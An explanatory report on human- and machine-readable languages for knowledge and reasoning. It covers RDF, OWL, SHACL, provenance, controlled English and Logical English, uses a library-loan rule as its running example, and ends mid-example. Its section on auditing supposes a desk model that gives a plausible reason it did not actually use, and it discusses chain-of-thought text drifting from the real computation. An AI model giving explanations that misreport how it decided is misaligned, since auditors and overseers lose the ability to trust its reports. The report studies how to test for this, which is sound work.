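# Shared languages between people and AI: how knowledge and reasoning can be written so that both can read them and people can audit them

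## What a shared language for people and machines is, and what it means to audit one

An intermediate language is a notation that both people and machines can read, and that carries knowledge, rules or reasoning between them. Some are decades old. For example, the Semantic Web formats RDF and OWL state facts and definitions as links between named things, and proof languages let a mathematician write an argument that a program can check step by step. Others arrived with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Such a model can write out its reasoning in English before it answers, and researchers have begun to translate the numbers inside a model into English sentences.

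People want such a language mostly so that they can inspect a machine's knowledge, the rules it follows and how it reached a conclusion. Language models make this hard. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), a paper on what became of the Semantic Web, describes them as answering fluently "with no inspectable account of what they hold". One response is to pair the model with a stricter notation. In *GURU* (2026), a system of cooperating software agents for engineering work, the language model is deliberately limited to translating a user's intent into a "Common Internal Language" of explicit concepts, values, rules and procedures, which the agents then reason over.

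*NormCode* (2025) keeps one plan for an AI system in several formats. An author drafts the plan in natural language, a compiler adds types and bindings until a machine can execute it, and a reviewer reads a narrative version before anything runs. Its designers hold that these are the same plan at different levels of explicitness, so no information is lost and no ambiguity is added. But compiling an ambiguous draft means choosing one reading of it, and a reviewer who sees only the narrative may not notice the choice. An auditor of any such language should therefore ask whether the text has a meaning that someone can check, and whether it reports what the system actually computed.

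### Earlier attempts at a language of meaning

People wanted an exact language of meaning long before there were computers. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a universal notation for concepts, with rules of calculation, so that two people who disagreed could compute the answer. The Universal Networking Language (UNL), which the United Nations University in Tokyo started in 1996, had the narrower purpose of representing a sentence's meaning in a form from which programs could produce the sentence in other languages. UNL turns each sentence into a graph. "Blue" becomes blue(icl>color), an English headword with a constraint that rules out its other senses, and 46 relations such as agent, instrument and place connect the concepts. Pierre Lévy goes further in INTLEKT's *IEML*, an essay on his own Information Economy Metalanguage. He claims that it has the expressive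 power of a natural language and that a program can compute what each expression means, because the meaning is an explicit function of the syntax. IEML cannot rely on the words of any one human language, so it is harder for people to read, and for now they have to annotate material in it by hand. In both languages, somebody must also decide which formal expression matches what a speaker meant.

AI researchers turned the same wish into a design problem with competing demands. In *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) distinguish five roles that a knowledge representation plays. It is a surrogate for things in the world, so that a program can plan the assembly of a bicycle without touching one. It is also a set of commitments about what to notice and what to ignore, a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, a medium for efficient computation and a medium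 of human expression. For the last role, they think how easily people can say something matters more than whether they can say it at all, because when something is possible but very hard to express, users may never learn whether the language lacks the means or they have misunderstood it. Lecture slides from MIT (2006) reduce the practical side to two tests, whether we can understand an expression and whether we can generate the right one. Davis and colleagues also warn that no surrogate matches the original completely. Auditors therefore can't rely on checking the inferences alone, because even a system that draws only sound inferences will reach false conclusions through errors elsewhere if it reasons for long enough.

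### A library rule in English

Suppose a small library has this rule: "A member may borrow a book unless one of theirs is overdue." Everybody understands such rules, but they still cause trouble. *DPCL* (2022) notes that library regulations are a classic example in the formal study of what people may and must do, known as research on normative systems. *Deontic logic in the representation of law* uses the library regulations at Imperial College as its main example.

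Suppose that Ana returned a book three weeks late last spring and has nothing on loan today. She may borrow if "is overdue" means overdue now, but not if the librarian meant to exclude people with a history of late returns. The present tense favours the first reading, but a librarian who meant the second could easily have written the same sentence. Suppose also that Ben has a library book at home and nobody entered a due date for it. The rule doesn't settle whether his book is overdue. "Theirs" presumably covers books on loan to the member and not books that the member owns, but we can infer that only from common sense. "Unless" might mean that a member with an overdue book must not borrow, or only that this rule doesn't give them permission, in which case a librarian could still make an exception.

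A librarian settles such cases by asking a colleague. A program that applies the rule mechanically needs the answer beforehand. The answer comes from a formal semantics, a set of rules that fix what each expression of a language means, regardless of who or what wrote it. According to the overview article *Knowledge Representation*, a formal notation also needs a precisely defined syntax, which determines which strings of symbols are well formed, and an inference procedure that a computer can carry out in reasonable time.

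How a rule defines "overdue" can change its result. *DPCL* presents a language for writing norms. In its library example, borrowing an item creates a record of the lender, the borrower, the item and a one-month time limit. The borrower has a duty to return the item, and breaks it when the present time is later than the limit. A rule built on this definition checks only whether an item is overdue now, so Ana's late return last spring would not count against her.

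Whether the program lets Ben borrow depends on how it treats missing facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the records contain all facts of a certain kind, so the program may treat a missing fact as false. It then concludes that Ben has no overdue book and may borrow. Without the assumption, the program can't derive whether he has an overdue book, and it has to stop or ask. Neither convention is right in general, so for an audit, the definition of the language or of the particular rule should make clear which one applies.

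None of this guarantees that the formal rule is the one the library wanted. If the committee meant "ever overdue" and the programmer wrote "overdue now", the rule is unambiguous but wrong. Translation accuracy is how well a formal text matches what the original text or its author meant. It is separate from formal semantics, and usually a person has to judge it.

### Readable, interpretable, actionable

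A machine may be able to open a file without being able to use it, and people often confuse the two. Weiland, Islam and colleagues (2022) found no widely agreed definitions, so they defined three terms in *FDO Machine Actionability*, a proposal for a forum that develops ways to package research data. One line of the library's loan file, with the value 2026-03-01 in a column headed "due", illustrates all three.

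The line is machine-readable if a program can use a specification of the file's structure to pick out elements such as a field or a date. It is machine-interpretable if the program can also relate those elements to a definition held somewhere, so that "due" means the day by which the borrower must return the item, not the day on which the library expects a delivery. It is machine-actionable if someone has also specified operations for that type of element, such as comparing the date with today's and refusing a new loan if it has passed. Others define these terms differently. The OPEN Government Data Act, a US law of 2019, counts data as machine-readable only if no semantic meaning is lost in processing, which requires more than structure.

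*maDMPs as FDOs* (Miksa, 2024) gives an example from data management plans, the documents in which researchers set out how they will look after their data. One plan has the question of who is responsible, wrapped in tags, and the answer "Moritz from our university." A program can extract that answer but can't determine which Moritz it refers to. The machine-actionable version uses a persistent identifier for the person and a term from a controlled vocabulary for the role.

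Actionability also comes in degrees. *Towards a Rosetta Stone for (meta)data* (2023) recommends stating which operation a dataset is actionable for, and with which tool. It also reports that data becomes harder for people to use as it is made more suitable for machines. An English sentence can report that an apple weighs 212.45 grams, with a 95% confidence interval from 212.44 to 212.47. The machine version is a sprawling graph, because it has to spell out everything that a human reader takes for granted. The paper suggests storing the full graph and showing people a simpler picture. That seems sensible, but an auditor who inspects the picture also has to check that it agrees with the stored graph.

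"Machine-interpretable" describes data whose meaning a program can look up, while "interpretability" in machine learning usually refers to how well people can understand a trained model.

### Text that a language model writes

Unlike the notations described so far, a language model's own text has no human designer who decides what an expression means. Understanding why requires a few basics of how the model works.

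A model reads and writes tokens, which Poleg describes in *The 50 Words That Explain AI* as syllable-sized chunks of text. The model is a neural network arranged in layers. Each layer takes lists of numbers from the layer before it, one for each token position, and computes new lists. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token that could come next, selects a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Nobody labeled the individual numbers in an activation or assigned them meanings.

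A chain of thought is a series of steps that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) points out that the term now covers methods ranging from prompts that ask for intermediate steps to further training on written examples. The model reads its own earlier tokens, so these steps can affect its later computation, much as talking aloud can help a person think.

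Much of this ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. All major general-purpose models now go through such training to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. If the score depends only on the final answer, it does not reward an accurate account of the steps.

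*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the steps in a chain of thought are attractive because they arrive "pre-interpreted", as sentences that state propositions, so nobody has to decode numbers. In the best case they could serve as a log of the model's thoughts, but only if elements of the written chain accurately reflect elements of the internal reasoning. *Position* (2025), whose full title tells researchers to stop anthropomorphizing these tokens, doubts that users can rely on this. It grants that some passages may read like reasoning, but argues that their readability may be accidental and might fade as developers train more heavily on outcome rewards. The two papers differ in mood, but both treat the link between the text and the computation as what matters. Experiments are needed to test that link, because how natural a chain of thought sounds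 tells us little about it.

### Two kinds of audit

An audit is an inspection by someone other than the author that can find an error or a breach of a stated requirement. For a text about a machine's knowledge or reasoning, an audit of content checks whether the text is true, valid or permitted, and a separate audit of faithfulness checks whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

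Suppose the library puts a language model at the desk and requires a written reason for each decision. The committee has settled that "overdue" means overdue now. Ana asks for a book, and the model writes, "Ana has no overdue book, so she may borrow." An auditor checks this against the loan records and the rule and finds nothing wrong. But the model might actually approve every request that contains a membership number, without using the loan records. Its explanation would then pass the audit of content but fail the audit of faithfulness. Rereading the explanation would not reveal this, but the auditor could test for it by adding an overdue book to a copy of Ana's record and repeating the request. If the model still approves, it did not base its decision on the reason it gave.

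Suppose instead that the model writes, "Ana returned a book late last spring, so she may not borrow." The sentence is faithful because it describes exactly how the model reached its answer, but it is wrong under the rule. This failure is probably easier to tolerate than the other, since the librarian can see the mistake and correct it.

The two audits also need different materials. To check content, an auditor needs the text, the rule and the records. To check faithfulness, the auditor needs access to the system, either to run it again on altered inputs or to examine its activations. An outsider without that access can check only the content. Faithfulness is much easier to establish when a program executes the text itself. If the library's software runs a formal version of the rule and implements its semantics correctly, the written rule is the one that produced the decision. There is no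 such guarantee that a model's chain of thought produced its answer.

*The TripleA Principle* (Vogt, Frühstückl and Alamenciak, 2026) defines auditability more narrowly, as the capacity to assess, from documented successes and failures, how well experience supports an operation. In its example, an ecologist looks up restoration procedures for a mangrove site, and the system flags that the water conditions there fall just outside the range in which one procedure has worked. The proposal is conceptual and leaves implementation and testing to later work. Such a track record would help an auditor judge whether advice is reliable, but not whether a model's stated reasons were its actual ones.

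### Six questions to put to every case

Proof languages, data formats and written chains of thought have little in common on the surface, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. This report uses the six questions below, which are its own and don't come from any standard.

1. Is the meaning fixed? There should be a formal semantics, or at least a definition that does not depend on who is reading.
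2. Can the intended reader follow it? The reader may be a mathematician, a lawyer or a member of the public, and a notation that suits one can defeat another.
3. Can a program check it? It matters what exactly the program checks: spelling and structure, consistency, or the truth of a conclusion given its premises.
4. Is it faithful? If the text claims to report a system's reasoning, it should reflect the computation that produced the answer.
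5. Does it come with a record of its origin? This record, the provenance, covers where a statement came from, who or what produced it, and from which sources.
6. Is its specification open? An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and that a known procedure maintains. Without one, an outside auditor may depend on the vendor's own tools to read the text at all.

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* partly overlaps with this account. It reserves the word "knowledge" for information whose meaning, conditions of application, origin, reliability and permitted operations are all explicit and machine-interpretable. The definition does not require faithfulness. That is reasonable for a curated database, since a table of loans is not meant to describe how a computer thought, but it is a serious omission when a model writes the text to explain itself.

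The English form of the library rule meets only some of the criteria. Any member can follow it, but no formal semantics fixes its meaning, so a program cannot check a loan against it until somebody chooses a reading. If the notice has no date or signature, a reader cannot tell who wrote the rule, when they wrote it, or whether the committee adopted it. Faithfulness becomes relevant only when a machine at the desk gives the rule as its reason for turning Ana away. Anyone may use English, but it has no published specification that settles what "overdue" means.

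## The Semantic Web: open standards for stating knowledge

The Semantic Web is an effort to express facts and definitions according to published specifications, which the English library rule lacks, so that programs can combine data from many publishers and draw conclusions from it. It began around 2001 with an article by Tim Berners-Lee and two colleagues. Its main languages are RDF for stating facts, OWL for defining terms, SPARQL for asking questions, SHACL for checking data and PROV-O for recording where data came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that sets technical standards for the Web, maintains all five.

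### Facts as triples

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, breaks information into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) uses the example of Bob, who is interested in the Mona Lisa. Bob is the subject, "is interested in" is the predicate and the painting is the object. Each statement is called a triple, and a set of triples is called a graph because one can draw it as points joined by arrows.

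Each part normally has a web identifier, which looks like a web address and names the same thing wherever it appears. The object can also be a plain value such as a date. Shared identifiers let a program merge data from publishers who never coordinated. If a social network publishes the interests of Bob and its other members, and another site publishes who painted what, the program can list everyone interested in Leonardo's paintings, although neither publisher planned for that question.

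The library's loan records could look like this in Turtle, one of the text formats for RDF:

```
lib:ana    a lib:Member .
lib:loan1  a lib:Loan ;
           lib:borrower lib:ana ;
           lib:due      "2026-04-10"^^xsd:date ;
           lib:returned "2026-05-01"^^xsd:date .

lib:ben    a lib:Member .
lib:loan2  a lib:Loan ;
           lib:borrower lib:ben .

lib:carla  a lib:Member ;
           lib:hasOverdueLoan lib:loan3 .
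lib:loan3  a lib:Loan ;
           lib:borrower lib:carla ;
           lib:due      "2026-03-01"^^xsd:date .
```

The prefix "lib:" stands for the library's web address, "a" means "is a", and a semicolon means that the next statement has the same subject. The records for Ana and Ben match the earlier example. Carla, a third member, never returned a book that was due on 1 March. An RDF graph is a static snapshot, so it doesn't update itself when Carla's loan becomes overdue. A program has to compare the dates every night and add the triple with lib:hasOverdueLoan.

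In RDF's formal semantics, a triple is true exactly when the relation holds between the things it names, and a graph is true when all its triples are. But W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) leaves open what most identifiers refer to. The meaning of lib:due has to come from the library's vocabulary, a list of its terms with definitions, usually in ordinary language. An auditor can use a program to check whether one graph follows from another, but still has to read the definitions to know what either graph is about.

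### Classes and inference

A small companion language, RDF Schema, lets an author declare classes and state what kinds of things a predicate connects. A reasoner, which is a program that derives conclusions from a graph, uses these declarations to infer new facts, though people often mistake them for checks. Suppose the library declares that lib:borrower always points to a member, and a clerk accidentally enters a book as the borrower. The reasoner will derive that the book is a member instead of reporting an error.

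OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds more ways to define terms. If an author declares that no book is a member, the clerk's mistake produces a contradiction that a reasoner can detect. An author can also record that two identifiers name the same person, or define a class by a condition. For example, the library might define a "clear member" as a member with no overdue loans, and state that every clear member may borrow. OWL is based mostly on description logics, which are restricted forms of logic that programs can reason with reliably. It has no natural way to let a librarian override a conclusion in a special case, so rules with exceptions need other languages, such as LegalRuleML.

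### What a missing record proves

An OWL reasoner can't derive that Ana is a clear member just because the records list no overdue loan for her. W3C defines one graph as entailing another if the second is true in "every possible arrangement of the world" that makes the first true. The library's triples are true if Ana has no overdue book, but they are also true if she has one that nobody recorded. In that second arrangement "Ana is a clear member" is false, so it doesn't follow from the triples, and neither does "Ana may borrow".

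This is the open-world assumption, the opposite of the closed-world assumption. It makes sense on the Web, where no publisher has all the facts. If another branch publishes its loans tomorrow, a reasoner may derive more about Ana, but it won't have to withdraw anything it derived today. The library can get its answer from OWL if the nightly program adds the statement that Ana has zero overdue loans. But then the program is assuming, outside the logic, that the records are complete, and it has to remove the statement when she keeps a book too long.

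SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, takes the data as it stands. An author describes the "shape" that the data should have, and a validator compares the two. This shape requires that no member have an overdue loan:

```
lib:NoOverdueShape
    sh:targetClass lib:Member ;
    sh:property [ sh:path lib:hasOverdueLoan ; sh:maxCount 0 ] .
```

Under the definition in W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), the validator counts the values it finds and reports a violation if there are more than the maximum. It finds none for Ana, and the software at the desk can treat that as permission to borrow. A SPARQL query can do the same:

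```
SELECT ?m WHERE {
  ?m a lib:Member .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?m lib:hasOverdueLoan ?loan }
}
```

It returns Ana and Ben. Including Ben may be a mistake, because his loan has no due date, so the nightly program had nothing to compare and added no triple. A second shape that requires every loan to have at least one due date would flag the missing date. The same requirement in OWL would not flag it, because a reasoner would conclude that Ben's loan has a due date that nobody has written down.

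| Member | OWL: is this a clear member? | SHACL: no overdue loan | SHACL: every loan has a due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | cannot tell | passes | passes |
| Ben | cannot tell | passes | violation |
| Carla | no | violation | passes |

An auditor who sees only that Ben passed the first check can't tell whether he owes nothing or whether his record is incomplete. The library should therefore publish its shapes and queries along with the data. The validator's report also helps, since it must identify the record at fault, the type of constraint and the severity for each violation. Results can depend on whether a reasoner ran first, so SHACL lets the author state which inferences the check needs. A validator that doesn't support them must signal a failure.

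### Where a statement came from

W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) is a vocabulary for provenance. It describes entities (such as files or records), the activities that produce or use them, and the agents responsible. In the summary by DCMI, the Dublin Core Metadata Initiative, an entity can be derived from another entity, generated by an activity or attributed to an agent. For Carla's overdue record, the library would state that last night's run generated it, that the run used the loan file, and that a particular clerk entered the due date. If Carla disputes the date, the auditor can ask that clerk about it.

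Recording who made a statement requires a way to refer to the statement. RDF lets a publisher put triples into a named graph and then describe the graph. Many people use the graph's name to indicate the source, but W3C warns that RDF has no standard way to tell other readers that the name means this. RDF 1.2, now in preparation, also allows a triple to appear inside another triple, so a publisher can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without making the claim themselves. This is useful for audits because a publisher can keep two conflicting reports and their sources in a database without endorsing either.

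However, a provenance record is only another set of triples, and PROV-O cannot prevent somebody from attributing a due date to a clerk who never entered it. PROV-O is also a general vocabulary for data, and logs of what an AI system did have their own standards.

### How a specification becomes a standard

Work on a new W3C standard usually begins with informal proposals and workshops. If enough people are interested, W3C staff and members draft a charter for a working group, and the members review it before W3C approves the group, according to W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023). The group then publishes working drafts. When the group and the staff agree a draft is ready, it becomes a Candidate Recommendation, which means it has been widely reviewed and developers should now try to implement it. A finished standard is called a Recommendation.

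Until August 2025, members' representatives reviewed a text at the Proposed Recommendation stage, between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation. W3C (2025) removed that stage and moved the review to the Candidate Recommendation stage. Under *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), the working group, the staff and the members, through their review, all help decide whether a text becomes a Recommendation. A text can also go back to being a working draft.

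| Language | Latest Recommendation | Revision under way |
|---|---|---|
| RDF | 1.1 (2014) | 1.2, Candidate Recommendation since April 2026 |
| SPARQL | 1.1 (2013) | 1.2, working drafts |
| OWL | 2, second edition (2012) | |
| SHACL | 2017 | 1.2, working draft of August 2026 |
| PROV-O | 2013 | |

The process is slow. Car reported on a W3C mailing list that the editors hoped to bring a SHACL 1.2 document to Candidate Recommendation in January 2026, and the core of the language was still a working draft at the end of August. But outsiders can read each dated version and comment on it. By the Candidate Recommendation, members of the working group have also committed to royalty-free licences, so an auditor can build a checking tool without paying them. Anyone can use public test suites to check how a tool behaves, although passing every SHACL test does not prove that it follows the whole specification.

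The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a more expressive alternative called Common Logic. According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, it is a family of languages that can express any sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some". Programs can translate between these languages through a shared XML format without changing the meaning. The standard doesn't specify inference rules or address efficiency, whereas OWL limits what people can express so that reasoners can finish. Common Logic could state the library rule more directly than OWL, but a missing overdue record still wouldn't prove that nothing is overdue, because ordinary first-order logic doesn't treat a missing fact as false either.

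### Wikidata

Wikidata, the open database that the Wikimedia movement launched in 2012 as a companion to Wikipedia, is probably the largest public test of this way of recording knowledge. Volunteers and their programs continually edit its more than 100 million items. Wikidata has its own data model but also publishes its content as RDF, which anyone can query with SPARQL.

A Wikidata statement can include more than a triple. Editors can add qualifiers, such as the years in which somebody held an office, and references to sources. They can mark a statement as deprecated instead of deleting it, so that readers can see that the claim exists and that the editors consider it wrong. They can also record that a property has no value, for example that a country has no official language. This distinguishes a known absence from a blank that nobody has filled in, which the library's records don't do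 for Ana and Ben.

The edit history is also public. An auditor who doubts a date of birth can open the reference, check whether it supports the date, find the edit that introduced it and see what else that account has changed. This depends on the references, which are optional and sometimes point only to another database that gives no source. The history shows which account made an edit, but not where the editor got the information. Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, are hopeful that crowd-verified sources like Wikidata can help to flag misleading content. That seems plausible for closely watched topics, but less so for items that few people look at.

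### What the programme achieved and what it never had

Large companies also adopted knowledge graphs. Google introduced the term in 2012 for the data behind the information panels in its search results, and Ibáñez and colleagues report that Netflix, Amazon and Facebook use such graphs to recommend films, products and posts. Outsiders can't audit these graphs as they can Wikidata, because the companies control who sees the contents.

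*Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, Achille Zappa's 2026 reassessment, credits the standards with becoming everyday infrastructure in science, but concludes that software did not become able to reason competently over all this data. The usual explanation is that annotation was expensive, communities didn't agree on their vocabularies, and nobody had much incentive to do the work. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* accepts that these problems slowed adoption, but attributes the lack of competence to what the languages left out.

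They left out the conditions under which a claim holds. In the paper's example, a triple states that a protein has a sugar chain attached at position 62. If another database reports a different sugar chain at the same position, the triples alone don't show whether the two records contradict each other or describe different tissues. If each claim also gives the organism, the tissue, the laboratory method and the source, a program can tell the cases apart. The languages also don't connect terms to operations. A program that holds a description of a sugar chain can match its name, but RDF and OWL don't specify which tool compares two such structures. Finally, there is no standard way to declare what a knowledge base covers. If the library could publish a dated statement that its file contains every loan from its own branch, other programs could determine when to treat a missing record as a "no".

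This diagnosis is persuasive, particularly on coverage, but RDF can already express some of what is missing. Named graphs and the new triple terms let people attach conditions to a claim, and the paper acknowledges that these mechanisms exist, but there is no agreement on which conditions to record in each field. The rest of the paper's programme is largely unbuilt, and there are no experiments yet. The paper says its argument that an external store of claims is necessary would fail if a system without one could reliably check, connect, derive and act on statements, and refuse questions beyond its knowledge.

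### Language models as readers and writers of graphs

Language models reduce the human work involved, because they can do much of the writing. A model reads a passage from an article and proposes triples, and a validator checks their shape before anyone stores them. A model can also turn a user's question into a SPARQL query and, after a database runs it, put the result into prose.

According to *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, assisted extraction has cut the cost of writing detailed claims "substantially". The paper doesn't measure how often the extracted claims are wrong, which matters because a validator misses many of the likely errors. Suppose a model reads 01/03/2026 on Carla's loan slip as 3 January instead of 1 March. The result is still a well-formed date, so every shape accepts it, and somebody has to compare the triple with the slip to find the mistake. The paper therefore recommends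 recording the model version and source passage for each extracted claim, which at least makes the comparison quick.

Errors in queries are easier to find. If a model writes a query for members who have returned a book when the user wanted members with nothing on loan, an auditor can read the query, spot the mistake and run a corrected version. An auditor can't do this when a model answers from memory. But the audit covers only the part of the answer that came from the query, and a model can add a sentence of its own when it writes up the result. To prevent this, the paper proposes a model that outputs references to stored claims, from which a program then produces the text. It is an open question, as the paper acknowledges, whether such a model would write well enough to be useful.

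### Three objections

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999) that systems often fail because they ask people to formalise too much. Users have to learn the system's categories and break their thoughts into pieces that fit. Much of what they know is tacit and hard to write down. They may also have to choose a structure before they understand the problem, and that choice hinders them later. A structure that suits one person or task may not suit another. Many people respond by leaving fields empty or putting everything under "other". Ben's due date could easily be missing for this reason.

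Language models answer part of this objection, since a librarian can write a note and a model can propose the triples. Shipman and Marshall themselves favoured systems that let people start informally and add structure later, often with suggestions from the software. But somebody still has to review the suggestions, and a claim with conditions, evidence and provenance takes longer to review than a bare triple. A model also doesn't solve the problem of premature structure, since it will pick a meaning for "overdue" even if the library hasn't decided on one. The work is easiest to justify where many people will reuse the data or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

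In his essay *Metacrap* (2001), Cory Doctorow argued that metadata, the descriptions people attach to their own pages and products, can't be trusted because people lie when a false description brings them visitors. They are also lazy and careless, and they judge their own work poorly. Even honest people disagree about how to classify things, and any scheme of categories favours somebody's interests. He thought search engines did better to rely on what people do, such as which pages they link to, than on what they say about themselves.

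The history of Schema.org supports both sides. Bing, Google and Yahoo! launched this shared vocabulary in 2011 so that website owners could describe their pages to search engines, and some of the descriptions influence what Google shows. Owners therefore have a reason to do the work, which they rarely had in the early Semantic Web, but also a reason to exaggerate. Provenance is a better defence than asking everybody to be honest, because readers who know that a shop is praising its own products can give the praise less weight. Berners-Lee once imagined an "Oh yeah?" browser button that would show why a page deserved trust, but Ibáñez and colleagues note that no popular browser ever included it. Doctorow's point about categories is harder to answer. RDF allows competing vocabularies and links between them, but people still have to make the links and argue about whether they are right.

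Raggett (2025), writing on the mailing list of a W3C community group on knowledge representation, argues that formal logic is rarely useful in practice. It can explain a conclusion by proving it from axioms, he says, but only by adopting "a distorted and oversimplified view of the world". Everyday knowledge is full of exceptions, vague terms and matters of degree. Neural networks handle these much better, although people can't inspect their statistics the way they can inspect a proof. Raggett would rather have machines give explanations that people can understand and argue with, in the tradition of Aristotle's rhetoric. W3C's primer lists him as a member of the working group for RDF and SPARQL, so he knows those standards well.

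*Metadata and Vocabulary for Knowledge Representation Learning* (Di Maio and Jian, 2025) comes from the same W3C community but takes the opposite view. Di Maio and Jian argue that explicit, shared representations let developers, experts and users inspect what a system works with, and that designers of modern AI rarely use them. Their contribution is an early list of terms without agreed definitions, so it gives the case little support. A stronger reply is that an explanation people can follow and argue with may still fail an audit of faithfulness.

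The two sides are closer on the scope of formal languages than they sound. Raggett still sees a use for explicit representation in preventing misunderstandings within and between businesses, in records for tax and legal purposes, and in the technical language of official standards. Library loan records fit that list. He is probably right that nobody will capture everyday common sense in OWL, but a library doesn't need that to determine whether Carla's book is late.

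## Controlled English and rules written as code

A librarian who knows the lending rules still can't check a SHACL shape without learning the notation. Controlled natural languages are meant to remove that obstacle. They restrict the grammar and vocabulary of a human language to reduce or remove ambiguity while keeping it readable. Some programming languages for law are similarly designed to keep the code close enough to the statute for a lawyer to compare the two. If this works, someone who knows the subject can audit the rules without being a programmer.

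### Simplified English and formal English

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 such languages based on English, the oldest from 1930, and groups them by purpose. Some help people understand each other, especially when their native languages differ, and some make texts easier to translate. Others make a formal notation look more natural, and these need a formal semantics.

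Companies use Simplified Technical English mainly to make technical manuals easier to read. Languages of this kind have rules such as "Keep sentences short" and "Avoid the use of pronouns". A library could follow them and write, "Do not borrow a book if you have an overdue book." A newcomer to English would find that easier than the original rule, but no program could work out from it whether Ben's book, which has no due date, is overdue. A sentence in a formal controlled language can look just as plain, but it has exactly one translation into logic.

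Kuhn rates languages for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity, each on a five-point scale. Ordinary English gets the top mark for expressiveness and naturalness and the bottom mark for precision and simplicity. Propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", gets the opposite marks. Controlled languages are spread between these extremes, so an auditor can't tell from the label "controlled English" alone whether a text has a fixed meaning.

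### One sentence in Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since 1995, is a formal language that looks like English. In ordinary English, "Every member borrows a book" can mean that each member borrows a book, possibly a different one, or that they all borrow the same one, as in a reading group.

ACE settles this with an interpretation rule. Words like "every" and "a" take effect in the order in which they appear, and each covers the rest of the sentence. Since "every" comes first, we pick a member first and then look for a book. In slightly simplified form, the result is:

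```
∀x ( member(x) → ∃y ( book(y) ∧ borrow(x, y) ) )
```

For every x, if x is a member, then there is some y such that y is a book and x borrows y. Different members may borrow different books. An author who means the same book has to write "There is a book that every member borrows", which becomes:

```
∃y ( book(y) ∧ ∀x ( member(x) → borrow(x, y) ) )
```

A parser translates the text automatically, and writers who don't like the reading it assigns have to rephrase. ACE removes the ambiguity for the program but only partly for people, because a reader who doesn't know the rule can still take the first sentence in the second sense.

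ACE also has two kinds of "not". "It is false that Ben has an overdue book" means that he provably has none. "It is not provable that Ben has an overdue book" means only that the available facts don't prove that he has one. Only a rule with the second wording would let Ben borrow. A reader who knows to look for it can therefore see from the sentence whether the rule assumes an open or a closed world.

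### How well people understand it

It is hard to test whether people understand a formal sentence, because if they are asked to pick the right paraphrase, they may just match the words. *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2009) tested understanding with diagrams instead. Each diagram showed a small world of people and objects, with arrows for relations such as "sees". Fifteen people who were not experts in knowledge representation looked at four diagrams and judged ten ACE statements about each as true or false. They had five minutes per diagram and almost no explanation of the language. They judged 85% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and took an average of 21 seconds per statement.

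They made most of their mistakes on a few constructions. Many thought that "nothing but presents" implies at least one present, which it doesn't in logic. Many also misjudged a conditional whose condition was never met. Such a conditional is true in logic, just as "every overdue book is a dictionary" is true in a library with no overdue books. Kuhn expects people to make the same mistakes in any language, and they matter for audits because rules often contain these constructions.

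*Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (2013) adapted this method to compare ACE with Prolog and SOUL, two notations for querying the structure of software. Twenty graduates and advanced undergraduates in software engineering tried all three. For each language, they had up to ten minutes to study examples and up to six minutes to judge ten new statements about a diagram.

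| Language | Correct out of 10 | Time for learning and test |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 9 | about 9 minutes |
| Prolog | 7.1 | about 12 minutes |
| SOUL | 6.1 | about 12 minutes |

The difference between ACE and Prolog is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). It is striking because more than half of the participants had used a language like Prolog before, while 70% had never used one like ACE. So the claim that controlled English is easier to read has good support, though from small groups and simple diagrams. But in both experiments people judged given sentences against a complete picture, while an auditor also has to notice when a necessary sentence is missing.

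A program can find some errors that readers miss if it has other information to compare the text with. The developers of Mondrian, a visualisation tool, believed that its central component, Core, didn't depend on the others. When researchers wrote "No component is used by Core" in ACE, a reasoner reported a contradiction with facts that another program had extracted from the source code. The researchers found about ten improper dependencies, and later versions of Mondrian fixed them all.

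### A general rule and its exceptions

Laws often state the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Logical English expresses an exception as an extra condition in the general rule. Robert Kowalski and three colleagues describe the language in *Logical English for Law*, a paper in a volume edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*. Software translates Logical English into Prolog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules, and turns the answers and their explanations back into English. There are no pronouns. "A person" introduces somebody, and "the person" refers back to them within the same rule. The library rule could look like this:

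```
a person may borrow a book on a date
if the person is a member
and it is not the case that
    the person has an overdue loan on the date.
```

a person has an overdue loan on a date
if the person holds a loan
and the loan is due on a second date
and the second date is before the date.
```

Any member of the library committee could read this aloud and agree with it. It refuses Carla and lets Ana borrow. But it also lets Ben borrow, because "it is not the case that" in Logical English relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be shown from the records as false. The phrase reads like ordinary negation, so nothing in the wording shows a reader that Ben can borrow because of a gap in the records.

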